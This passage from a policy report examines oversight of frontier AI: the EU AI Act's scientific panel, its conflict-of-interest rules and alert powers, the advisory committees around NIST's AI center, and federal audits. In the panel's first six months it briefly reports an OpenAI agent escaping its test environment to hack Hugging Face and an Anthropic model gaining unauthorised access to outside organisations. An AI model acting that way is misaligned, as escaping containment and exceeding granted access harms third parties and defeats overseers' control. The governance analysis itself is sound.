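Somebody therefore has to decide which contracts could affect a member's judgment. A paid consultancy could, unlike a chatbot subscription. An agreement that gives an academic early access to an unreleased model is harder to classify, because the academic receives no money but may badly want access to the next model too. The call for applications stated the ban without the qualifying phrase and made it take effect on the day a candidate applied. But the regulation is the binding text, and it gives the AI Office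 room to allow an early-access agreement.

If a panel member breaks the independence rule, the AI Office may take "all appropriate measures", including dismissal. The breach is not a crime, although a similar breach can be one for US advisers under section 208.

### Ties left to disclosure

For everything else, the regulation relies on a public declaration of interests, in which members must list anything that may compromise their independence or could reasonably be thought to. The form attached to the call shows what they have to declare in practice.

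| Tie to a developer | Barred during the term | Covered by the form |
|---|---|---|
| Current job | Yes | Yes |
| Current consulting contract | Yes, if it could affect independence | Yes |
| Past job or consultancy | No | Yes, for the past five years |
| Shares | No | Yes, above €10,000 or with at least 5% of the votes |
| Grant or free computing for the member's university | No, if only the university has the contract | Yes, for the past five years |
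| Job at an evaluation firm that developers pay | No, if only the firm has the contract | The job, but not the firm's customers |
| Spouse's, parent's or child's interests | No | Yes, if they could seem to undermine independence |

People who have worked for a developer can still join the panel. One member, Miles Brundage, led the policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI, according to *Miles Brundage (Miles)*, a biography from the research training programme MATS. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* dates his departure to October 2024, about 20 months before the Commission appointed him. Brundage now runs a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies, so he seems unlikely to want his former employer to escape scrutiny.

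The regulation sets no cooling-off period before a member joins the panel or after they leave it. An engineer who left a developer just before the application deadline in September 2025 would have been away from the company for eight and a half months when appointed, but only because selection took that long. Members do promise to report changes in their interests, including upcoming activities, so a member who agrees to join a developer should declare it before starting the job.

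The rules leave a bigger gap on shares, because a former employee can keep a large holding in a developer throughout the term, provided they declare it. The form has spaces for the company's name and a description but none for the value of the holding, so readers may be unable to tell whether a member owns €11,000 of shares or several million.

The form handles grants better. Applicants must declare support given to their research institution as well as to themselves, and the form expressly covers non-monetary support, which would include free use of a developer's computers or models. But the yes-or-no answers may not distinguish serious ties from trivial ones. A professor whose whole laboratory depends on a developer ticks the same "yes" as one whose university once received a small sponsorship, and only the description can show the difference.

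Neither the test nor the form directly covers ties to developers through an evaluation firm. Suppose a member works for a company that developers pay to test their models. The member has no contract with a developer, so on a literal reading the ban does not apply. The member must name their employer on the form, but no question asks directly about the employer's customers. A careful applicant could mention them under the final question, which covers anything else that might seem to undermine their independence. Adding a question about customers would be simpler, since paid testing is one of the main ways outsiders learn to test models.

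The ban also doesn't mention people who finance developers without being providers themselves, such as investors and philanthropists. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the United Nations' AI panel had close ties to donors who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU form could reveal such a tie, because it covers support from any organisation with an interest in the panel's field, but the member could still serve.

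Officials review each declaration form and decide whether there is a conflict. Answering "yes" to a question does not by itself disqualify anyone. Officials can refuse to appoint the person, or appoint them but keep them out of certain meetings, drafting work, discussions or votes. The regulation requires members' declarations to be published but does not mention these restrictions. A reader who finds that a member owns shares in a developer may therefore not be able to tell whether that member helps to write advice about that developer.

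The Commission's page about the panel links to a single document containing the members' declarations and biographies. It gives no count of how many members declared a tie to industry, so anyone who wants a total has to go through 60 declarations. The call told applicants that the Commission would use technical measures to keep the forms out of search results. One argument for this is privacy, because the forms can include details about relatives. But the Commission publishes the forms to allow public scrutiny, and a journalist who searches for a member's name and a company's may never see the form that connects them.

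### Eliminating conflicts or balancing them

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wanted a stricter approach in which officials would appoint only people with no conflicts of interest. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), ICCL's letter to the Commission, argues that AI companies have put so much money into universities and think tanks that officials cannot manage the resulting conflicts. ICCL thought appointing only people without conflicts would be easy because the Commission and the member states already fund leading academics.

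ICCL also cited a March 2024 judgment in which a drug company successfully challenged a decision because of doubts about the impartiality of the experts behind it. A frontier developer could try the same against the AI Office. If it succeeded, one panel member's undeclared consultancy might undo an enforcement decision even though the advice was sound.

Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s advanced AI strategy depends on a scientific panel*, an opinion article published before the appointments, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that the best people in the field often have research grants from industry or contracts to attack its models to find weaknesses. It says these ties need not be a problem if a decent number of other members have none and the panel as a whole is impartial.

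Impartiality as a group makes sense when all 60 members vote, but it gives much less protection when a few members do the work. For each task, the Commission may appoint a leader, called a rapporteur, and two contributors. If 20 of the 60 members had money from developers and the Commission picked three members at random, there would be a 71% chance that the team included at least one of the 20 and a 26% chance that they formed a majority.

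When the Commission chooses experts for a task, it must consider their expertise, availability and possible conflicts of interest, and it consults the panel's chair. The group approach therefore still depends on officials checking each person for each task, which ICCL thought they could not do well. ICCL's own solution, however, would exclude many of the people who know how frontier developers test their models.

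### Two formal powers

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. A set share of members must support either step, and the panel then depends on the AI Office to act.

| | Qualified alert | Request for information |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Any members | The rapporteur for an existing task |
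| Support needed | A majority, 31 of 60 | One third, 20 of 60 |
| Who decides next | AI Office | AI Office, then the Commission issues the demand |
| Time limit | Two weeks once complete | Two weeks once complete |
| If the Office says no | It closes the alert | It must give the panel its reasons |
| Report to the AI Board | Required before the Office acts | Required regularly, on all requests and decisions |

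#### Qualified alerts

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets out two grounds for an alert. Members can issue one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations meets those conditions. An alert on the second ground can lead the Commission to designate the model, and its developer must then assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

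The 31 votes needed to issue an alert are a majority of all 60 members, not just of those who vote, so a member who withdraws because of a conflict of interest has the same effect as one who votes no. Conflicts can therefore favour a developer even when members properly withdraw. If ten members with ties to a developer withdrew, 31 of the other 50 (62%) would have to support an alert about its model. If 20 withdrew, the share would rise to 78%.

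The panel's rules of procedure could soften this. The regulation requires the panel to write voting rules that include a "silence procedure", under which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. If the rules allowed this for alerts, members who were too busy to reply would no longer block one.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its enforcement powers. That is quick for the Commission, but the Office can delay the start of the two weeks by asking for more information, which makes the alert incomplete. The regulation does not limit how often the Office may ask or how long the whole exchange may take.

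If the Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, and then the panel's secretariat appoints three members to advise on the measures. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert, though the panel can send another. The regulation does not require the Office to explain why it closed the alert or to tell the Board. This is odd because the Office must give reasons when it turns down a request for information, which needs only 20 supporters.

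The public may not hear about a closed alert either. The secretariat has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from trade secrets and other sensitive material. Alerts are not explicitly included, though one could argue that an alert counts as an opinion. Publishing a yearly count of alerts received and closed would reveal no trade secrets, and would at least help members of the European Parliament know when to ask questions.

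#### Requests for information

The second power, to request documents, has a lower threshold, but only a rapporteur can use it, and the Commission appoints the rapporteurs. If the Commission has not appointed one for a subject, the panel cannot formally request documents on that subject, even if all 60 members want them.

A rapporteur with 20 supporters must show that the task is impossible without the information, and that the request goes no further than necessary. This could be difficult, because someone who suspects that a developer ran a poor safety test may not know which documents would prove it, or what the developer calls them.

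The AI Office then weighs the request against the developer's interest in keeping trade secrets. If it agrees to the request, it may prepare a formal demand for the Commission to issue. Even after the documents arrive, the rapporteur must explain how the team will keep the information confidential, and the Office can withhold it if it foresees a security risk.

Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the documents, and only for a limited time. These limits are reasonable, since giving 60 people access to a developer's secrets would make a leak much more likely. But they complicate the vote on an alert. If the three members find something alarming and want the panel to warn the Office, they need 31 votes, at least 28 of them from people who have not seen the evidence. Those members would have to trust their colleagues or refuse to vote for a warning they cannot check.

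Many alerts will therefore probably rest on public information or members' own research. That may be enough when the model is already on sale and anyone can test it. Members will find it much harder to say anything useful about a model that its developer has not yet released.

### The AI Office as secretariat

The AI Office also provides the panel's secretariat, jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat identifies and manages members' conflicts of interest, and the panel can adopt rules of procedure only if the secretariat proposes and agrees to them.

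The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members can also prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time, but the regulation does not provide for paying them to do so. They therefore do the panel's most independent work unpaid, on top of their normal jobs.

The panel can work well under the Office's management as a source of advice about developers, because the Office has to protect confidential information and knows which questions it needs answered. The panel is much weaker as a check on the Office. If officials became too lenient towards a developer, the same officials could decline to appoint a rapporteur on the subject, turn down a request for documents and close an alert. They could do all this within the rules, perhaps without anyone outside noticing.

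Unlike the US reactor safeguards committee, the EU panel has no legal right to review each new case. Article 68, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, does forbid its members to seek or take instructions from anyone. This protects their answers to the Office but gives them no influence over what the Office asks.

If three panel members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside witnesses. The secretariat must then publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. The panel cannot use a hearing to force a developer to hand over anything, but it may be the easiest way for members to put a concern on the record when they cannot get 31 votes or don't want to leave the matter to the Office alone.

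### The first six months

The panel started work shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Office needed the help because its evaluation unit was smaller than the panel, with 36 staff according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

That summer an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about such losses of control. The agenda also covered whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better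 ones.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. The Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed in November that the panel had contributed questions to the requests. The Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result.

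This is the best evidence so far that the panel has had some influence, though it is hard to say how much. The Commission says the panel contributed after the special meeting. If its questions went into the requests that Euronews reported, members had at most five days to write them, but the Office may have sent more questions later. The Commission does not identify which questions came from the panel, and the Office might have asked all of them anyway.

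The panel also seems to have contributed informally. The Commission's account mentions no rapporteur and no vote by a third of the members. Neither was necessary, because the Office had already decided to question the companies and only needed to add to its list. Such advice is probably quicker and more useful than a formal request, but it works only when the Office wants to ask.

The companies may not have to answer. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because a model can escape during testing, before its developer has put it on the market. If the Act does not cover such a model, a qualified alert about it could also fail.

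The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting. (Uuk notes that its chair and vice-chair had joined a meeting of the Advisory Forum a week earlier.) The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it wanted scientific help, and invited members to suggest topics of their own to discuss with it. Members, almost a quarter of the way through their two-year term, spent the afternoon deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

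The Commission has not announced any qualified alert. Its page about the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions none, and neither does its report on the November meeting. The panel may have issued an alert that was not published, since the Office is required to disclose little. But members had no strong reason to issue one over the summer's incidents, because the Office was already questioning both companies.

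## The advisory committees around NIST and its AI center

CAISI is part of NIST, the US agency for measurement and technical standards, so it comes under NIST's outside committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT). Two other outside groups also work on AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) advises the president on AI policy, and the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium brings companies, universities and other organisations into NIST's technical work.

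VCAT has the best claim to oversee CAISI because it is legally required to review NIST's programmes. In practice, it has learned about the center mainly from short briefings by NIST staff, at meetings that also cover subjects such as quantum technology, manufacturing, cybersecurity and the state of NIST's buildings.

### Seats reserved for industry

VCAT descends from a visiting committee that Congress created for NIST's predecessor in 1901. That committee had to visit at least once a year and report on the efficiency of the scientific work and the condition of the equipment. In 1988 Congress replaced these inspections with advice on policy.

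The current rules are in section 278 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*:

- NIST's director appoints at least nine members for three-year terms. A majority must come from US industry, and none may be a federal employee.
- The committee reviews NIST's general policy, organisation, budget and programmes. It must meet at least twice a year, and a third of the members can call a meeting in writing.
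- Members elect their own chairman.
- The committee writes an annual report to the secretary of commerce, who submits it to Congress. It can also send both of them extra reports on specific policy matters.
- It may have up to four professional staff, whom the director appoints and the committee directs.

Some of these powers are strong for an advisory committee, especially the right to report to Congress on any subject it chooses. But section 278 gives members no right to see test results or draft findings. It also has no equivalent of the rule that sends every reactor application to the ACRS, so CAISI can test a model and finish its report without VCAT hearing about it.

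In 1988 Congress required at least five of VCAT's nine members to come from industry. It raised the minimum to ten of 15 in 1996 and lowered it to a simple majority in 2017. FACA also requires VCAT to be fairly balanced, but a challenger would struggle to argue that an industry majority is unfair, because Congress required it.

For most of NIST's work, the majority makes sense. Manufacturers buy NIST's reference materials (samples of known composition, used to check instruments) and rely on its calibrations. An error in a sample harms their own products, so they have good reason to complain. CAISI, by contrast, tests what frontier developers sell, and a developer may benefit if a test misses a problem.

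The trouble is more with developers than with industry in general. A hospital or an airline that buys an AI model wants the test to be accurate, much as a manufacturer wants an accurate reference sample. The statute calls for a cross-section of traditional and emerging industries, so a director could fill the industry seats with AI customers, or fill several of them with people from the companies that CAISI tests.

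Under the statute, a quorum is a majority of the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter under discussion. If three of nine members had a conflict, four of the other six would make a quorum. Section 278 has no rule on whether the three must leave the room.

### The members

NIST's *VCAT Current Membership*, a page last updated in April 2025, lists nine people. Three worked for companies (Microsoft, IBM and the chemicals firm Solugen) and a fourth had left the test equipment maker Keysight. Even counting the fourth, industry was one seat short of a majority. But the law doesn't define "from United States industry", and a generous reading could include Cherry Murray, a physicist at the University of Arizona who spent much of her career at Bell Labs.

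Jason Matusow, who ran Microsoft's corporate standards group, chaired VCAT at the time. Vinton Cerf of Google had been a member until December 2024. Both companies develop AI models and later agreed to let CAISI test them. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI, whose models the institute was already testing. There is no sign that either man tried to protect his employer, and VCAT's work gave them little opportunity to do so.

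Industry's share seems to have fallen since then. Two university members joined in March 2026, and Michael Holland of the University of Pittsburgh became chair (Boeckl, 2026, *NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT)*). In June, *NIST Organizational Updates* (Boeckl, 2026) introduced Stefan Leichenauer of SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company. If everyone whose term had not expired was still serving, companies then held three of the nine seats, none of which belonged to a developer with a known CAISI testing agreement. The committee was therefore less exposed to frontier developers than the statute would allow, but only because of the director's choice of members.

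### Five recommendations on AI

VCAT's main published work on AI is in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), which covers March 2024 to February 2025. NIST staff briefed members on the launch of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and discussed with them how NIST's AI projects fit together. The committee described the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and was "pleased to see all of the rapid progress made in the last year". It did not assess any of the institute's evaluations.

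Five of the report's 19 recommendations were about AI. Section 278 does not require a reply, but NIST's chief of staff replied to them publicly two months later (Boehm 2025, *NIST's Response to VCAT 2024 Annual Report Recommendations*).

| VCAT's recommendation | NIST's reply |
|---|---|
| Explain in AI guidelines how the technology works and why it produces "counterfactual output" (presumably false statements), and help the public understand the statistics behind training | "Likely beyond the NIST mission space" |
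| Balance science against outside requests, so that the work does not fragment | The work already has a common goal |
| Strengthen responsible AI practices inside NIST | NIST publishes voluntary guidance and helps other agencies to use it |
| Study AI's energy consumption and develop ways to measure it | A report on the subject would follow later in 2025 |
| Give staff more chances to learn about AI | NIST holds an annual-style AI event and was piloting a language model for staff |

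The only new work NIST promised was a report on energy. When its staff briefed VCAT on AI the following March, their slides did not mention that report. NIST's reply about staff training described what it was already doing, and its reply about responsible practices answered a slightly different question from VCAT's, which was about NIST's own conduct.

NIST refused the first recommendation, and it may have been right that a general explanation of language models was somebody else's job. But its official account of the meeting, *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes, June 10-11, 2025* (2025), does not record the refusal and describes NIST's replies as steps "to fully implement the committee's recommendations".

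None of the five recommendations dealt with CAISI's independence, the terms of its agreements or the quality of its tests. Even if NIST had carried out all five, nobody would have learned from them whether the center was too lenient.

### The briefings of 2025 and 2026

At the same meeting in June 2025, NIST (2025) told the committee that the AI Safety Institute was becoming CAISI and would serve as industry's main point of contact in government. This was a large change for a body that tested industry's products. The minutes list one topic of discussion after that presentation, goals for speeding up progress in NIST's priority areas. In a later session, members asked about a planned AI "acceleration center" involving NIST, CAISI and companies, including how to balance quick results against long-term research.

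The fullest briefing came on 27 March 2026, when CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, shared a session with three other NIST officials, who covered the agency's laboratories and its internal use of AI. According to their slides (NIST, 2026), CAISI's agreements with frontier developers give it access to models before and after release, and the developers waive their terms of service so that testers can attack the models' safeguards. CAISI shares the results with developers confidentially to help them improve the safeguards. It also leads a taskforce of federal agencies that tests models for national security risks and passes the findings to other parts of government.

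A sceptical committee could have asked many questions about the slides. They listed only two reports evaluating particular developers' models, both on DeepSeek, a Chinese company. According to another slide, Chinese models were much more vulnerable than others to agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions make an AI agent work for an attacker. That may well be true, but an agency with a mission to promote American AI has an interest in finding it, so members could have asked who had checked the comparison.

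NIST put different questions to them. It asked how to engage stakeholders on AI development and adoption, which other areas of AI interested the committee, and how to speed up partnerships and the hiring of researchers. According to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes, March 27, 2026* (2026), the discussion covered coordination between laboratories, the use of AI within NIST and the future of the consortium. (The minutes give only topics, so a member may have asked something sharper in passing.)

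Members then planned their next annual report, concentrating on the budget, charging for NIST's services, coordination with other agencies and the overlap between new technologies. The budget was a reasonable priority, since NIST had a $1.7 billion maintenance backlog and shrinking funds for its own research. A committee of about nine part-time members that covers atomic clocks, wildfires and a nuclear reactor can't give CAISI much attention. The law lets the committee hire staff to help, but the minutes list nobody in that role.

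The public did not fill the gap either. The Federal Register's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology* (2026), the official notice of the March meeting, set aside about half an hour for public comments. The only speaker was an intern from the city of St. George, Utah, who wanted NIST's guidance to be more practical for local governments.

VCAT next met on 16 and 17 June 2026, the same month the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. NIST's *June 16–17, 2026 VCAT Agenda* (2026) lists sessions on manufacturing, cybersecurity, robotics, quantum technology, biotechnology and standards, but none on CAISI or on AI as a whole. Members could have raised either topic without outsiders knowing during a two-hour closed session, which the Federal Register (2026) described as a discussion of organisational policy, budgets and priorities.

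The committee's position became more awkward in July, when CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as the center's acting head. This put CAISI under the same person who appoints VCAT's members.

### The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee

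NAIAC covers a broader subject and is further from CAISI's daily work. Congress created it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which requires the secretary of commerce to choose members from universities, companies, non-profits and federal laboratories. The committee advises the president on matters such as American competitiveness, research, the workforce, and whether the government adequately addresses safety and security. It must report to the president and Congress at least every three years.

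The Commerce Department appointed the first 27 members in April 2022. About half worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and Anthropic. Several of these companies were among those with the most to gain from federal AI policy, though no single company could have controlled a group that size. Other members came from universities, research groups and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. The chair, Miriam Vogel, ran EqualAI, a non-profit that works on bias in AI.

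Those first three-year appointments ended in spring 2025, and it is unclear whether NAIAC is active now. A president can't abolish a statutory committee alone, but a commerce secretary who doesn't want its advice can leave seats empty. In their March 2026 slides, NIST's officials described the agency's AI programmes and outside partners at some length but did not mention NAIAC.

A revived NAIAC could usefully advise on whether CAISI should have statutory powers or more money. But the committee was not designed to examine individual tests, and the law that created it gives members no access to a developer's confidential results.

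### The AI consortium

The consortium began in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. By March 2026 NIST was calling it the NIST AI Consortium, and it had more than 290 member organisations, including frontier developers, smaller companies, universities and civil society groups. Members sign a cooperative research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise or tools. The consortium's original working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, tests of what models can do, attacks on safeguards, and safety and security.

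The consortium is a sensible way to develop test methods, but it has no duty to review CAISI's conclusions and does not report on the center to Congress.

The consortium can also add to CAISI's dependence on companies. Suppose a working group is choosing a standard test of whether a model can hack into a network. A developer's engineers probably know which tests their own model does badly on, and they can argue for a different one on respectable technical grounds. Universities and rival firms may object, if they have the time and know enough about the model. An outside overseer would therefore want to know how the consortium made such a choice.

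### Noticing a softened finding

Suppose CAISI's testers use a simple jailbreak to get an unreleased model to help with a cyberattack. The developer complains, and the jailbreak is described as "sophisticated" in the final report. An outsider would have to see both versions of the report or repeat the test to notice the change.

VCAT would normally do neither. Its members might hear months later that CAISI had completed several evaluations. They would need a tip, perhaps from a worried tester, before they could act. Three of the nine members could then call a meeting, and the committee could write to Congress. Neither of the other two groups has a formal route of this kind.

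NAIAC would be even less likely to find out. Some consortium members test models themselves, so they might have a chance once the model was on sale. METR, an evaluation non-profit that has an agreement with CAISI, could discover that the simple jailbreak still worked and compare its result with CAISI's. But METR would be relying on its own testing, and it would need a published CAISI finding for the comparison. CAISI has not been publishing its findings since June.

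So none of the three could be expected to notice without help from someone inside CAISI.

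## Audits of NIST by the inspector general and GAO

The Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) each have a legal right to NIST's records, including drafts and emails. If a test report were softened, either office could obtain both the original and softened versions. VCAT and the other groups around NIST have no legal right to these records.

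So far, neither auditor appears to have published an audit devoted to CAISI or its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, however, the inspector general published a highly critical report on another NIST programme, the National Vulnerability Database. The report gives a good idea of what an audit of CAISI could achieve.

### The two auditors' powers

An auditor compares what an agency did with a criterion, such as a law, a contract or the agency's own promise, whereas an adviser tells the agency what it should do. US government auditors normally build a finding from four parts: the criterion, what they found instead, the cause and the effect. The agency can reject an auditor's recommendation, just as it can reject advice, but it has to answer in writing.

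The inspector general works under the Inspector General Act of 1978. In its budget request, Commerce OIG (2026) describes its authority as covering all of the department's programmes and operations, including those that contractors and grantees carry out. GAO's powers come from Title 31 of the United States Code.

| | Inspector general | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start an audit | The inspector general, or Congress by law | The head of GAO, Congress by law, or a congressional committee |
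| NIST's records | All records about its programmes, unless a statute expressly limits the inspector general's access | Records about its duties, activities, organisation and spending |
| A company's records | Can subpoena them | Only where a law or an agreement gives GAO access |
| If NIST refuses | Can report the refusal to the secretary and Congress | Can sue, with some exceptions |

The secretary of commerce can ask the inspector general for an audit but cannot forbid or stop one. Anyone else can suggest a subject, including through a public hotline. The president can dismiss the inspector general, and President Trump dismissed many inspectors general at other agencies in 2025.

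GAO does most of its work at Congress's request. Its policy is to give requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as those from the chair, so the minority party could request an audit of CAISI without the majority's agreement.

For an AI institute, the most useful difference between the inspector general and GAO is the inspector general's subpoena power. If CAISI had not kept a developer's letter of complaint, the inspector general could demand a copy from the developer. But the inspector general generally can't compel people outside government to testify.

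### From complaint to report

The audit of the vulnerability database went through these steps:

1. The inspector general chose the subject. Commerce OIG's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) explains that the office picks projects by risk, and also considers legal requirements, requests from Congress and hotline tips. In April 2024 more than 50 security specialists had written to Congress and the commerce secretary to ask for an investigation of the database.
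2. The office announced the audit in a memo to NIST. Gooding (2025), in *NIST Under Federal Audit for NVD Processing Backlog and Delays*, reported it in May 2025, 13 months after the letter.
3. The auditors gathered evidence. They read contracts, policies and notes of team meetings, interviewed managers, analysts and users, watched the analysts at work, and surveyed the people who had signed the letter.
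4. They sent NIST a draft on 2 April 2026.
5. NIST replied on 23 April, with its agreements, objections and corrections.
6. The office published the final report on 26 May, with NIST's full reply attached.
7. NIST then had 60 days, until 25 July, to supply an action plan. Twice a year the inspector general also gives Congress a list of recommendations that the department has not carried out, as in Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

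GAO's procedure is similar, and it keeps a public record of whether agencies have carried out each recommendation.

The final report came just over two years after the specialists' letter. That is slow for an audit of an AI institute, because a developer may have replaced a model by the time auditors explain how the institute tested it.

### The National Vulnerability Database

The database is a free public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another federal agency, sponsors the programme that gives each flaw an identifying number. NIST's contractors then add details, including a severity score and a list of affected products. Security teams and their software use these details to prioritise fixes.

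According to Commerce OIG's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), work on the database almost stopped in February 2024, when the contract for it ran out. The next contract was open only to small businesses, and NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor could not compete because it had been bought by a larger company. NIST did not sign a new contract until May 2024, and the new analysts were not fully trained until November. CISA had also stopped funding the database, after supplying nearly $3.8 million, about half of the database's funding, in the 2023 financial year.

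NIST publicly promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. At the start of June the backlog was about 13,000 flaws, and new ones kept arriving. The auditors calculated that NIST needed to process about 6,200 a month to meet the deadline. It has never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and the auditors estimated that even a fully trained team doing nothing else could have processed only about 5,300. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000, and NIST had missed its deadline by more than a year and had not set a new one.

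The auditors blamed much of this on poor planning, as NIST had no strategic plan for a database that it called a key part of the country's cybersecurity. They also found that:

- NIST was late in processing 34% of the 226 flaws they checked that attackers were known to be using. (The auditors set the limit of one weekday themselves, because NIST had no standard for what counted as timely.)
- When CISA began analysing flaws too, NIST would not use its results until March 2025, because the database would have credited them to NIST's analysts.
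- The two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times, which cost NIST about $200,000.
- For several months, the database's public dashboard gave wrong figures for the status of flaws. Three-quarters of those who answered the survey said they relied on the database less than before.

The duplicated work cost less than 3% of the funding the database received in 2023 alone. The larger burden fell on users, who had to analyse flaws themselves or pay someone else to do it.

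### NIST's reply and what it changed

NIST agreed with all six recommendations.

| Recommendation | NIST's reply in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Write a strategic plan | It was drafting one |
| Plan how to clear the backlog, with a target date and priority for critical flaws | It was drafting a plan and a new way to set priorities |
| Adopt a policy that minimises severity scoring | It would no longer routinely score flaws that already had a score |
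| Give outsiders an efficient way to supply details of affected products | It was evaluating options |
| Coordinate with CISA immediately | It had contacted CISA |
| Write a communication strategy | It was developing one |

NIST's lawyers called Commerce OIG's draft unfair and incomplete. They said it ignored NIST's legal duties, including a duty to score the severity of flaws. But the law they cited covers flaws in open-source software, and NIST conceded in its technical comments that it might not have to calculate a separate score for every flaw. Commerce OIG added some legal background to the final version and kept its findings.

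NIST had a stronger response to the criticism about funding. The auditors wrote that the official in charge of the database had been unwilling to ask for more money. NIST replied that the division had asked, and that the database had received one-off sums of about $2.3 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025. It also pointed out that submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The auditors and NIST may be describing different months, since NIST's leaders transferred extra money only after the work had stopped.

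The reply is attached to the report, so anyone can read this argument. VCAT's minutes, by contrast, did not record that NIST had refused one of the committee's recommendations.

NIST changed its practice before the final report came out. On 15 April, 13 days after receiving the draft, it announced that it would analyse only three categories of flaws. According to *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management* (Smith, 2026), these are flaws attackers are known to use, flaws in software federal agencies use, and flaws in software the government classes as critical. NIST still lists other flaws but may mark them "Not Scheduled".

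This is a reasonable way to use a limited number of analysts, but it makes the backlog a less useful measure, because NIST could report a much smaller one just by no longer planning to analyse many of the flaws.

It is hard to say how much of the change was due to the audit. NIST had started to accept other organisations' severity scores in June 2025, just as the audit began, and the rising volume would probably have forced it to set priorities eventually. The audit may also have prompted the strategic plan. When the auditors asked to see one, managers said NIST had none. They later said they had begun to write one, though it is unclear when they started. Much remained to be done in June 2026, when *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, urged NIST to coordinate better with other agencies, modernise the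 database and rebuild users' trust.

### Audit coverage of CAISI

The inspector general must report every year on the department's most serious management problems. These reports have discussed AI mainly as something the department uses. Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2024) came out when the AI Safety Institute was almost a year old. Its AI section covered the department's own AI systems, the patent office and NIST's guidance, and noted that much of that guidance was voluntary, but it did not name the institute. The AI section of the next report, Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025), did not mention CAISI either.

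The latest report, for the 2027 financial year, came out on 1 October 2026. Commerce OIG's summary gives three broad themes, including "Safeguarding National Security and American Business Interests". The summary does not mention CAISI, though that theme would fairly describe the center's mixed mission.

The inspector general's work plan for 2026 lists 23 projects. Two are specifically about NIST. One examines payments under its semiconductor subsidy programme, and the other examines its awards to manufacturing institutes. Laws or funding rules required 11 of the projects, so the inspector general was free to choose only the other 12.

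CAISI's small size probably makes it less likely to be audited when auditors choose subjects by risk. Transformer puts the center's funding at about $15 million this year, in a department with an annual budget of around $11 billion. An audit of CAISI would be unlikely to save much money, and savings are one of the results that the office reports to Congress. But the center's influence on safety has little to do with its budget, so a ranking based on spending would underrate it.

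GAO has published several reports on AI, but on other subjects:

- GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is an inventory of 94 government-wide requirements on AI and of the groups that advise on it.
- GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which members of Congress requested, deals with how agencies buy AI.
- GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on 20 November 2026, is about AI's uses in attack and defence.

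The closest model for an audit of CAISI is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of how the Pentagon oversees its own responsible use of AI. A Senate committee requested the review in a 2024 report accompanying the annual defence bill. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office responsible for that oversight had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. GAO recommended that the office address its staffing needs and define who does what in the forum where officials discuss problems. GAO can't enforce its own recommendations, but it suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier ones on AI.

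### What an audit of CAISI could examine

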